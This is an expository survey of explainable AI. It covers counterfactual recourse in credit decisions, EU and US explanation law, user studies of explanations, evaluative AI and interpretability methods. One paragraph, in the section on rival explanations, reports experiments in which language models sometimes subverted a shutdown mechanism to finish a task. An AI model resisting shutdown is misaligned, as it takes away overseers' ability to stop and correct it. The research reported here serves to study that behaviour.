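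One remedy is to give advice that would still work under the worst model that retraining might plausibly produce. Suppose retraining could move each of the second lender's weights, 2 for income and 3 for debt, by up to 0.1. The worst case for the applicant is 1.9 × income − 3.1 × debt. With an income of 6.5 and a debt of 3, she would then score 3.05 and be refused. She would need an income of 7, another £5,000 a year, to be safe against retraining. For larger models, a program can repeatedly find the change to the weights that most undermines the current advice, then improve the advice to withstand it.

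Other methods look for inputs that the model scores highly. Jiang and colleagues report that this is not always enough for complex models, where the score may fall sharply for slightly different inputs, so some methods also require similar inputs to score well. Exact solvers can guarantee that advice stays valid for every change to the weights up to a chosen size, though they need more computation. A recession could still lead to a larger change. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, at the risk of lending to people whom its new model would refuse.

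Advice can also fail without any new data. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals, and a counterfactual for one of these models is quite likely to fail for another. Suppose an equally accurate alternative to the second lender's model approves everyone who earns at least £70,000, whatever their debts. Paying off £10,000 would get the applicant approved by the original model but wouldn't change the alternative's decision. The same problem arises when a lender takes a vote among several models, because a change that reverses the vote may still leave some of them rejecting the applicant. One method chooses the models and the counterfactuals together, and uses only the chosen models to make the decision.

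People also rarely carry out advice exactly. An applicant aiming for £55,000 might end up with £55,100. She would expect the extra £100 to do no harm, but a complex model's decision boundary can be so irregular that £55,000 is approved and £55,100 is not. Jiang and colleagues say she might then doubt whether the counterfactual had explained the model at all. Several methods now search for advice that holds for every value within a margin of the target.

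### Who chooses the advice?

In 2020 Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued that counterfactual explanations, and the lists of reasons that American lenders give, depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- A change to a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The training data are enough to show how changes to different features compare.
- The features matter only to the decision at hand.
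- The model is stable, has only two outcomes, and never penalises someone for going further in the recommended direction.

Treating features as relevant to only one decision is a mistake, because changing a feature can affect other parts of a person's life. For example, an applicant who sells her car to get a loan may get it but lose her job as a result.

Their deeper objection is that whoever selects an explanation has power over the applicant, because many true explanations are usually available and the selector decides which one she hears. Selecting well requires knowledge of her life, so a lender that wants to respect her choices must either guess what she can do or collect more data about her. More useful explanations also reveal more about the model, which the lender may want to keep secret.

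The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have since warned that the demand for feasible advice can lead to "explanation hacking". They argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead of recourse. A company could abuse its freedom to choose which explanation to give. For example, a bank that sells savings accounts could truthfully tell refused applicants that saving more would have got them approved, without mentioning that a smaller loan would also have been approved. Baron's imaginary bank similarly hid its use of race by counting a change of race as the largest possible change.

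Developers can also manipulate the model itself. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that developers can train a model for which the usual search finds recourse requiring similar changes from different groups, so that an auditor sees nothing unfair. But when someone makes a small, specific alteration to the data of people in a favoured group, the same search finds them recourse that requires much smaller changes. This works because many search methods can return a very different answer after a slight change to the input.

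Technical work has answered some of these criticisms. Causal recourse accounts for side effects, and robust methods drop the assumption that the model will never change. Offering several options leaves part of the choice to the applicant. Tabei designed the language-model search described in the previous section partly for this purpose, and the search rejects any edit to a feature marked as unchangeable. But someone still has to decide which features to mark, and a bank could hide an option by marking a feature that the applicant could in fact change.

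Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano have argued that people are owed recourse because it lets them exercise agency over their own lives. A family without a home may reasonably care more about getting one than about understanding the housing rules, but a list of both reasons would have helped them understand the refusal better and also shown them what they had to change. With such a list, an official could not have hidden either reason. Complete disclosure is riskier in computer security, where, as Arunkumar V notes, an attacker could use the reasons to probe the rules.

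### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. The woman who was refused a phone contract relied on a further right, to meaningful information about how such a decision was made. The GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision reached" only in its preamble, and in 2017 some scholars argued that it therefore gave no right to such an explanation.

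The Court of Justice of the European Union reached the opposite conclusion in its 2025 judgment in her case. According to the summary in the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court said only that it "could" be appropriate to explain the effect of different data, so a company may offer a counterfactual but does not have to, and need not make sure that anyone can act on it.

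The facts of the case show that an explanation may not contain usable advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that the company had told the woman it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the Viennese court listed date of birth, address and sex among the data that the company should disclose. Learning that a different date of birth would have improved her score might help her contest the decision, but she could not change her date of birth. The expert also wanted the company to give her the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was accurate.

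The company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Austrian law excluded access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that national law may not do this.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as set out in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, creates a further right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list of high-risk systems, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's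 *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes those that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits, job applicants and admission to education. Unlike the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of such a system. But Article 86 does not mention what the applicant could change.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet, because it seems to be in force while the definition of high-risk systems it depends on is not. A 2025 consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) said the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August, but the rules that classify these systems as high-risk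 will not apply until 2 December 2027. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, does not postpone Article 86, which grants the right.

The right is weaker still because the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly after it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On a literal reading, a bank could keep using its present credit model without ever having to explain a decision under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the new right is likely to have limited practical effect alongside the older GDPR right.

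### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American credit law has a narrower and more specific duty under Regulation B, which requires a lender that refuses credit to send a notice giving the principal reasons. The official guidance advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. In user studies of refusals with a single reason, Upadhyay and colleagues found that lists of principal reasons helped people obtain recourse as often as counterfactuals did. But Arunkumar V points out that a lender can follow the guidance and still give no recourse when more than four reasons apply. An applicant with five independent reasons against her could receive a notice listing four, deal with all of them, and be refused again because of the fifth.

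## Do these explanations help people understand and use AI systems?

An applicant may find the reasons for her refusal clear and satisfying without being able to say what the lender's model would decide about anyone else. Researchers who design explanations seldom check. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21 per cent included any test on users. Such tests measure at least four things:

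- how helpful, satisfying or trustworthy people say an explanation is
- how well they can predict the system's outputs on new inputs (simulatability)
- how good their own decisions are
- how willing they are to follow the system's advice.

An explanation that does well on one measure may not do well on others. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated app for managing blood sugar. People who received rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative said they understood the app better than people who received no explanation did. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong.

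### Over or under the limit

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues asked 127 people to try SafeLimit, a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. It uses a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, sex, how long the person spent drinking, and whether their stomach was full. Participants guessed the app's verdict on 40 people and learned the right answer after each guess. One group also read counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The rest saw only the verdict. Everyone then guessed the verdicts on 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

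| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Participants liked and trusted the counterfactual explanations much more than the causal ones, but the difference in accuracy between these two groups was small enough to be due to chance. Only the difference in accuracy between counterfactuals and no explanation was statistically reliable. The counterfactuals also contained more information, because they gave a number of units that would have kept John under the limit, while the causal explanations said only that four units put him over it.

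People predicted the app more accurately when they had to consider a feature with only two values, such as sex or a full stomach, than a number, such as weight. They also improved between the two phases only for the features with two values. The improvement did not depend on the type of explanation, so it probably came from practice. Warren and colleagues suggest that people find a feature harder the more values it can take, and drinking time in their materials had 60 possible values. Most algorithms for finding counterfactuals, including DiCE, ignore this difference between features. A refused applicant might find it easier to use advice to move from a "bad" credit rating to a "good" one than advice to raise a score from 3.4 to 4.6.

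### "Because" against "if"

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, removed the extra numbers. A counterfactual explanation might be that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and the matching causal explanation would be that she was under the limit because she drank few. They ran four experiments with 720 people in total. Some participants used SafeLimit, and others used ChemSafe, a fictional app that judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases with the features renamed, so body weight became "occupational exposure limit". Participants knew much less about chemical safety than about alcohol limits.

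Each participant saw 16 cases with the app's verdict and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then judged 16 new cases without help. In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's verdicts on the new cases. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but the two kinds led to equally accurate predictions.

In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the details described their own situation and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often, by about three or four percentage points. Celar and Byrne suggest that counterfactuals are particularly useful for people's own decisions because people use counterfactuals to plan what to do next.

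However, participants who had read counterfactuals did about 15 points better on cases where it was safe to go ahead, but about 8 points worse on cases where it was not. They were therefore more willing to drive or handle the chemical whether or not it was safe. Celar and Byrne count both errors equally, but driving while over the limit is a much worse mistake than not driving while under it, so it is doubtful whether the group with the higher score made better decisions.

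### When the app is wrong

In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every verdict and explanation, so the alcohol app might report that someone was over the limit because she had drunk few units. The table shows how often people's answers on the new cases agreed with the app's, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task | App | People | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
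| Predict the app | correct | 177 | 66% | 56% |
| Make one's own decision | correct | 173 | 63% | 57% |
| Predict the app | always wrong | 184 | 42% | 52% |
| Make one's own decision | always wrong | 186 | 43% | 53% |

People found counterfactual and causal explanations equally helpful here, and agreed with the app equally often with either. Familiarity mattered much more than the type of explanation. People who had watched the alcohol app give 16 wrong verdicts still predicted that it would get the new cases right. They seem to have relied on what they knew about alcohol rather than on what they had seen the app do. Prior knowledge probably also accounts for much of the 66 per cent in the first experiment. Every participant received explanations, so the experiments can't show how much the explanations added.

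Ignoring the faulty app was sensible when people were making their own decisions. The app was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so people who agreed with it 43 per cent of the time were right 57 per cent of the time. With a correct app, people were right 63 per cent of the time. The faulty app may therefore have done some harm, although different people took part in the two experiments.

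People rated the reversed explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals. They knew that drinking on an empty stomach doesn't keep anyone under the limit, but they didn't know enough about chemical ratings to notice similar errors. So an implausible explanation can reveal a faulty system, but only to someone who already knows the subject.

### Office plants and salaries

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people mistake a counterfactual about a model for a claim about the world. Participants advised a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise salaries. Others, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary, and a few, such as owning an office plant, seem irrelevant.

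The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group simply gave their opinions. Another learned that an AI system using these factors had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also received a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary.

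Compared with the AI's prediction alone, the counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend the factors, but did not make them think the factors were better predictors of salary. This suggests that people had begun to treat what the system used for prediction as a cause, rather than just being more impressed by the system. The effect was small overall, and there was no reliable effect for an advanced degree or the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already recommended strongly.

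In the second experiment, half of the 271 participants also read a note. Those who received counterfactuals read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations were about these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Counterfactuals again made people more willing to recommend the factors when there was no note, but among people who read one, those who received counterfactuals were no more willing than those who received only the prediction.

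A lender could easily add a similar warning to its explanations. But the note lowered the recommendations for almost every factor, so it may make people doubt genuine causes too. It also does not replace advice about what would work. Tom would be right not to buy the plant, but he would still not know how to earn more.

### Switching to the AI's choice

Byrne describes experiments on whether counterfactuals persuade people to change their minds. The experiments used a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A. But when the same options are described in terms of how many people will die, most choose B.

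After participants had made the usual choice, they learned that an AI system recommended the other programme. Only about a fifth to a quarter of them switched, compared with about half when a human expert made the recommendation. Between a third and nearly half switched when the AI added that the outcome in previous cases would have been worse under the programme they had chosen. A causal explanation, that the outcome in previous cases was good because of the recommended programme, did not have this effect.

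The counterfactual does not seem to give anyone a good reason to change their mind. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither choice is a mistake, and someone who prefers the certain option has no reason to give it up. The problem also states the chances of success, and past outbreaks cannot change them. If participants doubted those figures, a record of earlier cases would be relevant, but then the causal explanation should have persuaded them too, since it also implies that the recommended programme made the difference. Nobody could have observed what would have happened under a programme that was not used.

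Byrne's own account is more favourable. She suggests that people choose A without thinking through what it involves, and that a counterfactual prompts them to consider the alternatives and see that saving 200 people means letting 400 die. This is worth thinking about, because a preference that reverses with the wording is not well founded. But it gives people no more reason to choose the gamble than the certain option. To find out whether counterfactuals improve decisions or only make people more compliant, researchers could use a problem in which one programme is clearly better, and have the AI recommend the worse one half the time.

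### X-rays, adverts and cars

Counterfactuals help people more than some other kinds of explanation, but not all. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested them on 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare. Participants looked at chest X-rays and predicted whether a classifier had diagnosed pneumonia. Some could move a slider to turn the X-ray into a counterfactual, a realistic image altered to get the opposite diagnosis. Others saw one of two kinds of heat map, which highlight the regions that most influenced the classifier. The classifier was wrong on half of the 12 X-rays, so people could not succeed just by making the correct diagnosis.

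People with counterfactual images predicted the classifier far more accurately than those with either kind of heat map, and were more satisfied with the explanations. But they could see the images while they made their predictions. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier has almost certainly diagnosed pneumonia, and a person can work out that diagnosis without understanding the reason for it. What participants wrote afterwards is better evidence of understanding. Those who had seen counterfactual images were more likely to identify what the classifier looked for, which was cloudiness in the lungs. A heat map highlights an area but doesn't identify what the classifier found there. The study had no group without explanations, so the heat maps may have been useless or even misleading.

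People often prefer a simple list of the factors that mattered most in a decision to a counterfactual explanation. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, had 216 people choose between pairs of explanations for targeted adverts and refused loans, and another 960 do the same for approved and refused loans. People preferred the list for adverts and approved loans, but there was no reliable difference for refused loans. This makes sense if people want a counterfactual mainly when something has gone wrong, since few successful applicants need to know how they could have been refused.

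Respondents also usually preferred explanations with six features to those with three, although many algorithms try to change as few features as possible. However, the respondents were choosing for a fictional consumer, and the study did not measure whether anyone understood the decisions better.

Counterfactuals also did slightly worse than two other kinds of explanation in a study of self-driving cars. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to explain what one car did. A further 382 people rated the explanations, and they preferred explanations of the car's purpose, such as keeping pedestrians safe, and of what had influenced it, such as a crossing, to counterfactuals. The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, the better people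 thought it was. It made no difference whether the writers believed a human or a computer was driving.

The instructions may have put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. The writers had to explain why the car acted as it did, or how the scene had influenced it, but for a counterfactual they only had to describe changes that would make the car act differently. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can also convey a purpose, such as by saying that the car would have hit the pedestrians if it had not stopped. The researchers also animated the cars themselves, so no real system was making decisions that an explanation could describe correctly or incorrectly. The ratings show what people find satisfying, and an explanation that describes a car as having goals could be satisfying but false.

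### Evidence instead of recommendations

All these systems give a verdict and then explain it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that this is often the wrong way to help someone decide. Miller imagines two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, but most decision aids give advice the way Bluster does.

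Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. Suppose a doctor is examining a mark on a patient's back. A conventional system would offer a diagnosis and justify it. In Miller's example, the system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, and the doctor chooses which to explore and makes the final judgment. If she asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she learns that the mark's location, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour count against it.

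Evaluative AI changes what the doctor has to explain. With a conventional system, she has to work out what produced the system's diagnosis, whereas with evaluative AI she has to work out what disease would account for the patient's symptoms. Both tasks are abduction in Peirce's sense, but she was trained only for the second. A contrastive explanation does not give her the same help, because it supports only the system's own choice. It can explain why the diagnosis is not melanoma, but it does not give her the evidence for melanoma.

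Miller wants to prevent both over-reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right. He cites experiments in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, apparently because people paid them little attention. Making people commit to an answer before seeing the system's recommendation reduced over-reliance slightly, but participants liked this method least. By contrast, people liked counterfactuals more than they benefited from them.

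He also draws on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept every diagnosis open did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A system that displays the evidence against the user's hypothesis would support this habit.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in experiments with people. Its system calculates the weight of evidence, which depends on how much more probable a finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the hospital example, an error on an image from the old scanner was weak evidence that the classifier relied on scanner marks, and an error on an image from the new scanner would have been weak evidence against this. People who received evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than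 people who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They relied on the system less, but were slightly more likely to under-rely on it than people who received a recommendation.

That drawback could be large where the system is much more accurate than its users. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better when an organisation has to make a large number of decisions. He intends evaluative AI for people who are accountable for important decisions and have time to consider them. *Visual Evaluative AI* applies it to one such decision with a 2024 software tool that shows the evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

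*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study that used the approach, acknowledges that it takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, but he hopes they will pay more attention to evidence about their own ideas, which they chose to ask about.

Highlighting a few likely diagnoses would save the doctor some of this effort, but it would also make her depend on the system's judgment again. If the true diagnosis is one of the four that the system did not highlight, she may carefully weigh the evidence for the three it did highlight and still choose a wrong one.

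## How can rival explanations of a model's behaviour be compared?

Engineers investigating a misbehaving model start with surprising behaviour, think of possible causes, work out where those causes would lead to different results, and run the model to see what happens.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of a mistake by the language model Gemma-3-27B. A script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. Gemma may have been unable to follow the arithmetic, or the names "max" and "min" may have misled it. Renaming them "a" and "b" leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so it should help only if the names caused the mistake. With the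 new names, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

The finding rules out the hypothesis that the arithmetic was too hard, but other explanations remain. Gemma may treat the names as a description of the result, or it may repeat what is true of similar functions in its training data. Both hypotheses predict everything the researchers observed.

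This is abduction in the extended sense that Hoffman and colleagues take from Peirce. They stress that it depends on what the person already knows. Only someone who suspects that names can mislead a model would think of changing them. They criticise most explanation software for explaining single decisions and giving users a finished answer. They recommend tools that let people explore where a system works well and where it fails, and share what they find. A programmer can learn from the renaming experiment without repeating it, but she would need her own experiments to find out whether Gemma makes similar mistakes in her code.

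### Handing the reasoning to a machine

In *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*, Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022) argued that counterfactuals and scores for input features are data from which a person must still work out an explanation. They wanted software to take over more of this work by performing abduction itself. They distinguished selecting from a list of hypotheses, which existing techniques could partly do, from creating new ones, which they thought no machine could do reliably. They conceded that the final choice still rested with the user.

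Karvonen and colleagues have since automated much of the process. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts. A language model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, and an agent then proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. Another model judges how well the experiments support the explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars. CHIVE generates the possible causes as well as choosing among them, since nobody lists them beforehand. But Karvonen and colleagues expect many of its explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established.

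An experiment can rule out only hypotheses that predict a different result from the one observed. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials in which several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves, or they might have taken finishing the task to be their main instruction. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, and it stopped resisting. This rules out a self-preservation drive strong enough to override a clear instruction in that setting, but not a weaker drive that gives way to clear instructions, since that would produce the same result.

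### Virtues for explanations of a network's internal workings

Editing prompts shows which parts of an input matter, but not what happens between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it. Two teams in this field produced contradictory explanations of the same model, and both appeared valid. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a framework for choosing between such explanations.

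An explanation must first meet four conditions to be valid. It must concern the network itself rather than the method for sampling its outputs, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace a continuous chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. An explanation that only cites a correlation between two neurons, for example, fails the causal condition.

Explanatory virtues then rank the valid explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine lists from several philosophical traditions and give most of the virtues a formula. These are the main ones, with E standing for the explanation:

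| Virtue | Measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(data given E), for the data that E was fitted to |
| Co-explanation | log of P(all the data given E) ÷ the product of P(each item given E) |
| Fruitfulness | P(new data given E) |
| Simplicity | number of entities, length of the description, or length of the shortest program that generates it |
| Hard to vary | no small edit to E increases log accuracy minus complexity |
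| Lawfulness | whether E appeals to general principles about networks |

Co-explanation is the least familiar. Suppose the hospital's classifier misdiagnoses two scans. One hypothesis gives each error a probability of 0.5 but implies that the classifier will get both scans wrong or both right, so the pair of errors also has a probability of 0.5. A rival hypothesis gives each error the same probability but treats the errors as independent, so the pair has a probability of only 0.25. The hypotheses explain each error equally well, but the one that connects them makes the pair twice as probable, which gives it one bit of co-explanation.

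Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important qualities in an explanation. They illustrate this with an explanation that lists every calculation a network performs on an input. Such a list is valid and perfectly accurate, but it compresses nothing, treats each input separately and predicts nothing new, and nobody could read it for a trillion-parameter model.

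They then assess four methods, including clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. Clustering groups similar inputs and treats each group alike, which is simple and testable but doesn't identify causes. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity down into a small number of patterns, which researchers call "features", though they are not features of the input. These descriptions can be accurate and fairly simple, but some patterns may have little effect on the output, so a researcher could change the description without making its predictions worse. Circuit analysis finds a connected part of the network that produces a behaviour. It identifies causes well, but researchers usually study one circuit at a time and rarely connect their findings.

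Ayonrinde and Jaburi most favour compact proofs, a method for evaluating explanations produced by other methods. A researcher turns an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least a certain level. A good explanation yields a short proof that guarantees high accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

### Do the virtues indicate truth?

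Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a property as a virtue only if it is a reliable sign of truth. Fruitfulness has the strongest case for meeting this standard, because an explanation that keeps predicting new results correctly has passed tests it could have failed.

The case for simplicity is weaker. Training rewards a network for accurate outputs, and nothing guarantees that the resulting network will be simple. Measures of simplicity can also disagree. In earlier work on sparse autoencoders, Ayonrinde and others measured simplicity by the length of the description instead of the number of active patterns. This stopped the method from splitting patterns unnecessarily, which is a good reason to prefer the new measure but does not show that shorter descriptions are more often true.

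Their framework also favours more precise explanations, meaning those that would make narrower predictions if true. Van Fraassen's argument about informative theories suggests that precision is a reason to test an explanation first, but not a reason to believe it.

Requiring explanations to be hard to vary can even favour an incomplete explanation over a complete one. Suppose a network has two mechanisms, each of which can produce the right answer alone. A complete explanation describes both. Leaving one out makes the explanation simpler and no less accurate about the network's normal outputs, so the incomplete version scores better under the formula. The complete version scores better only if the data include what happens when someone disables a mechanism.

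Lawfulness is hard to apply because there are few laws. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also let researchers weigh the virtues according to their purposes, so two teams could agree on every score and still prefer different explanations. Norton criticised older lists of virtues for the same reason.

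### Scoring an explanation by its text

An earlier system, IBE-Eval, applied similar criteria to explanations in ordinary language. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, gave language models questions with two possible answers about a cause or an effect. Such a question might ask whether a plant died because nobody watered it or because someone painted the fence. The model wrote an explanation for each answer as a series of if-then steps, and IBE-Eval chose between them using four criteria:

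- **Consistency:** whether a logic program can derive the conclusion from the premise and the steps.
- **Parsimony:** how many steps the derivation needs, and how many new concepts the explanation introduces.
- **Coherence:** how strongly the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part, according to another language model.
- **Uncertainty:** how much the explanation hedges, with words such as "probably" and "might".

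A simple regression fitted to a small set of examples combined the scores. The table shows how often each method chose the explanation for the correct answer, as a range over three models (GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2). COPA and E-CARE are sets of questions on which guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Basis for the choice | COPA | E-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 51–55% | 54% |
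| Number of steps alone | 53–67% | 54–66% |
| New concepts alone | 58–67% | 57–66% |
| Coherence alone | 56–66% | 56–59% |
| Hedging alone | 61–70% | 56–60% |
| All combined | 70–77% | 70–74% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 47–63% | 43–61% |
| People | 91–100% | 90–92% |

Consistency was almost useless because the models could construct a valid argument for either answer. On average, they needed about 6 per cent more steps and 10 per cent more new concepts to defend the wrong one. Hedging was the best predictor overall, but it isn't really an explanatory virtue. A model may hedge because it already favours the other answer, in which case IBE-Eval is partly measuring which answer the model favours rather than how good the explanation is.

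IBE-Eval's scores also correlated more strongly with human judgments than GPT-3.5's did (0.64 compared with 0.31), although the human judges were the researchers themselves. GPT-3.5 is now a very weak standard for comparison, and much better judges were available for the study of housing refusals. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not check facts, so a false explanation can score well if it is short, coherent and confident. The system also assesses explanations of events in the world, so a good score does not show how the model reached its answer.

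Karvonen and colleagues apply a stricter test, simulatability. They gave a language model a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that describe a network's internal activity in words, but none of the tools improved the predictions. Their descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour. However, for edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated in only 0.6 per cent of cases that the concept caused the behaviour.

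### Changing what happens inside the network

Researchers can test whether some internal activity causes a behaviour by changing that activity. A network's activations are the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input. Ablation replaces some of these activations, often with zero. Patching replaces them with their values on another input, and steering shifts them in a chosen direction. Each method is an intervention in Woodward's sense and tests the counterfactual that if these activations had been different, the output would have been different.

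Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate three easily confused claims: that the activations contain some information, that the network uses it, and that a component performs a particular operation on it. Reading the activations can support only the first. An intervention that changes the output shows that a component matters, but not what it does. To establish its role, researchers have to state what operation they think it performs and find an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results.

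### Do small models plan their rhymes?

A dispute about how a model writes poetry shows how rival explanations can be tested. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The model might have improvised, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line, or planned, choosing "rabbit" first and writing towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines planning as requiring a representation of the future word that is active early and influences all the words leading up to it.

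If the model plans at the line break, changing its activations there should change the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. They suppressed both patterns and added one for "green", at each position in the text in turn. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a pattern for another word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time.

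Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested whether this holds for four much smaller open models, and divided the finding into three claims:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break.
3. Patterns for the planned word are active there before the line is written.

Only the second and third claims support planning. The first is also compatible with improvisation, because an intervention just before the rhyme could simply push the model towards another word.

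In each of the seven combinations of model, rhyme and pattern-finding tool, the intervention worked at only one position. In six, this was the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme, and in the other it was the position just before that. Interventions at the line break had no effect. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two combinations, where the new word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random patterns had a far smaller effect, but it was also usually greatest at the end of the prompt. The position therefore shows where any intervention has the most influence, not where the model selects the word.

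In these tests the model had only the rhyme left to write, so Jacopin also intervened at the line break and let the model write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the added word became the first word of the line and the rhyme six words later did not change, so the intervention was strong but affected only the next word.

A rival explanation was that the tools had missed the patterns that hold the plan. To test this, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in about 1.4 per cent of lines.

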